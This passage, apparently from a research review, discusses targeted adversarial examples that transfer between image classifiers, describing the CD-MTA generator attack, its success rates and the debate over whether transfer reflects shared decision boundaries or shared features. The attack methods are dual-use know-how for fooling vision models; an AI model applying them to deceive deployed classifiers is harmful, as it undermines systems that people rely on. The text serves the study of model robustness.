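Their own attack, CD-MTA, uses a generator that takes two photographs, one to alter and one showing the target class. The generator learns to make the source network's inner activations for the altered image resemble those for the target photograph, position by position. This is similar to the 2019 method, except that a trained generator alters the image. After training on 200 ImageNet classes, the generator can target any class for which the attacker has a photograph.

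On black-box models trained to recognise bird species, aircraft types and car models, CD-MTA reached the target class for 4.8% to 21.1% of images. An attack that ignored the target photograph would succeed about 0.5% of the time with 200 bird species, so CD-MTA clearly transfers to some extent. Its results are much weaker on datasets with ten classes. It scored between 5.8% and 13.1% on CIFAR-10 and STL-10, around or below the 10% expected from guessing, and did better only on house numbers, with 15.7% to 19.3%.

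The generator also worked on the 800 ImageNet classes it hadn't trained on, with 34.6% success from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121. A milder form of the leak remains, because the source network had learned all 1,000 classes with labels. The researchers checked that the generator wasn't falling back on familiar classes. When two earlier methods targeted the 800 new classes, about 30% of the resulting errors fell into the 200 training classes. With CD-MTA the share was about 20%, the same as with random noise.

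Middle layers were again the best to attack. In ResNet-50, these layers are in the same stage as the best layer in the 2020 tests. Attacks on the final scores and the layers just before them transferred less well to new classes.

### Do the class regions line up inside the networks?

Defenders of the boundary explanation can argue that class regions line up inside the networks, even if the output boundaries don't. Inkawhich and colleagues, who developed the feature-space attacks, assumed in 2019 that networks trained on similar data arrange their classes similarly, so that the direction from "pug" to "sea lion" is about the same in each. They took the 75.1% on CIFAR-10 as evidence for this, and attributed the 2.6% on ImageNet to less accurate networks whose boundaries differ more.

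Their next paper undermines that second inference. It used the same pair of ImageNet architectures, again with standard pretrained weights, and raised the rate from 2.6% to 30.9% by describing the target class better. The arrangement of classes can't have been the main obstacle if a better attack could raise the rate that much.

When the models have different class lists, the geometric claim becomes that the source model's region for "mountain tent" corresponds to the black-box model's region for "campsite". This can only mean that the same change to the pixels moves both networks towards related classes. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* rules out a shared direction in activation space, since it found that perturbations applied directly to hidden activations hardly transfer. To say which pixel changes work, one has to describe something in the image, such as the patterns that go with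 tents, and the feature explanation does this. The geometric version isn't wrong, but it can't predict on its own that "mountain tent" will work for "campsite" and that "boat" won't work for "large vehicle".

The attack's use of feature space doesn't rule out the boundary explanation either, because the small network $g_{\ell,t}$ is itself a classifier and the attack pushes the image across its decision boundary. The evidence against the boundary explanation is that the black-box model predicts a class related in content to the target class, even though the target class isn't one of its labels.

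Researchers who attribute transfer to shared representations still disagree about why two networks respond alike to the same pixels. The cause may be patterns that predict a class in real photographs, or it may be a by-product of how trained networks fit many classes into few dimensions, as Stevinson and colleagues propose. The experiments with separate photographs rule out accidents of one shared training set but not such by-products, because both networks still learned from photographs in similar ways, and related classes may overlap similarly in each.

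A black-box model whose features weren't trained would be a better test. If targeted examples from an ordinary network also produced the chosen class in such a model, the cause could hardly be an overlap between the features of two trained networks. In *Adversarial Vulnerability Transcends Computational Paradigms*, Hsain, Abdelkader and colleagues (2026) attacked classifiers that use a hand-designed summary of the edges in an image, but their attacks had no target class, so the loss of accuracy they found doesn't bear on this question.
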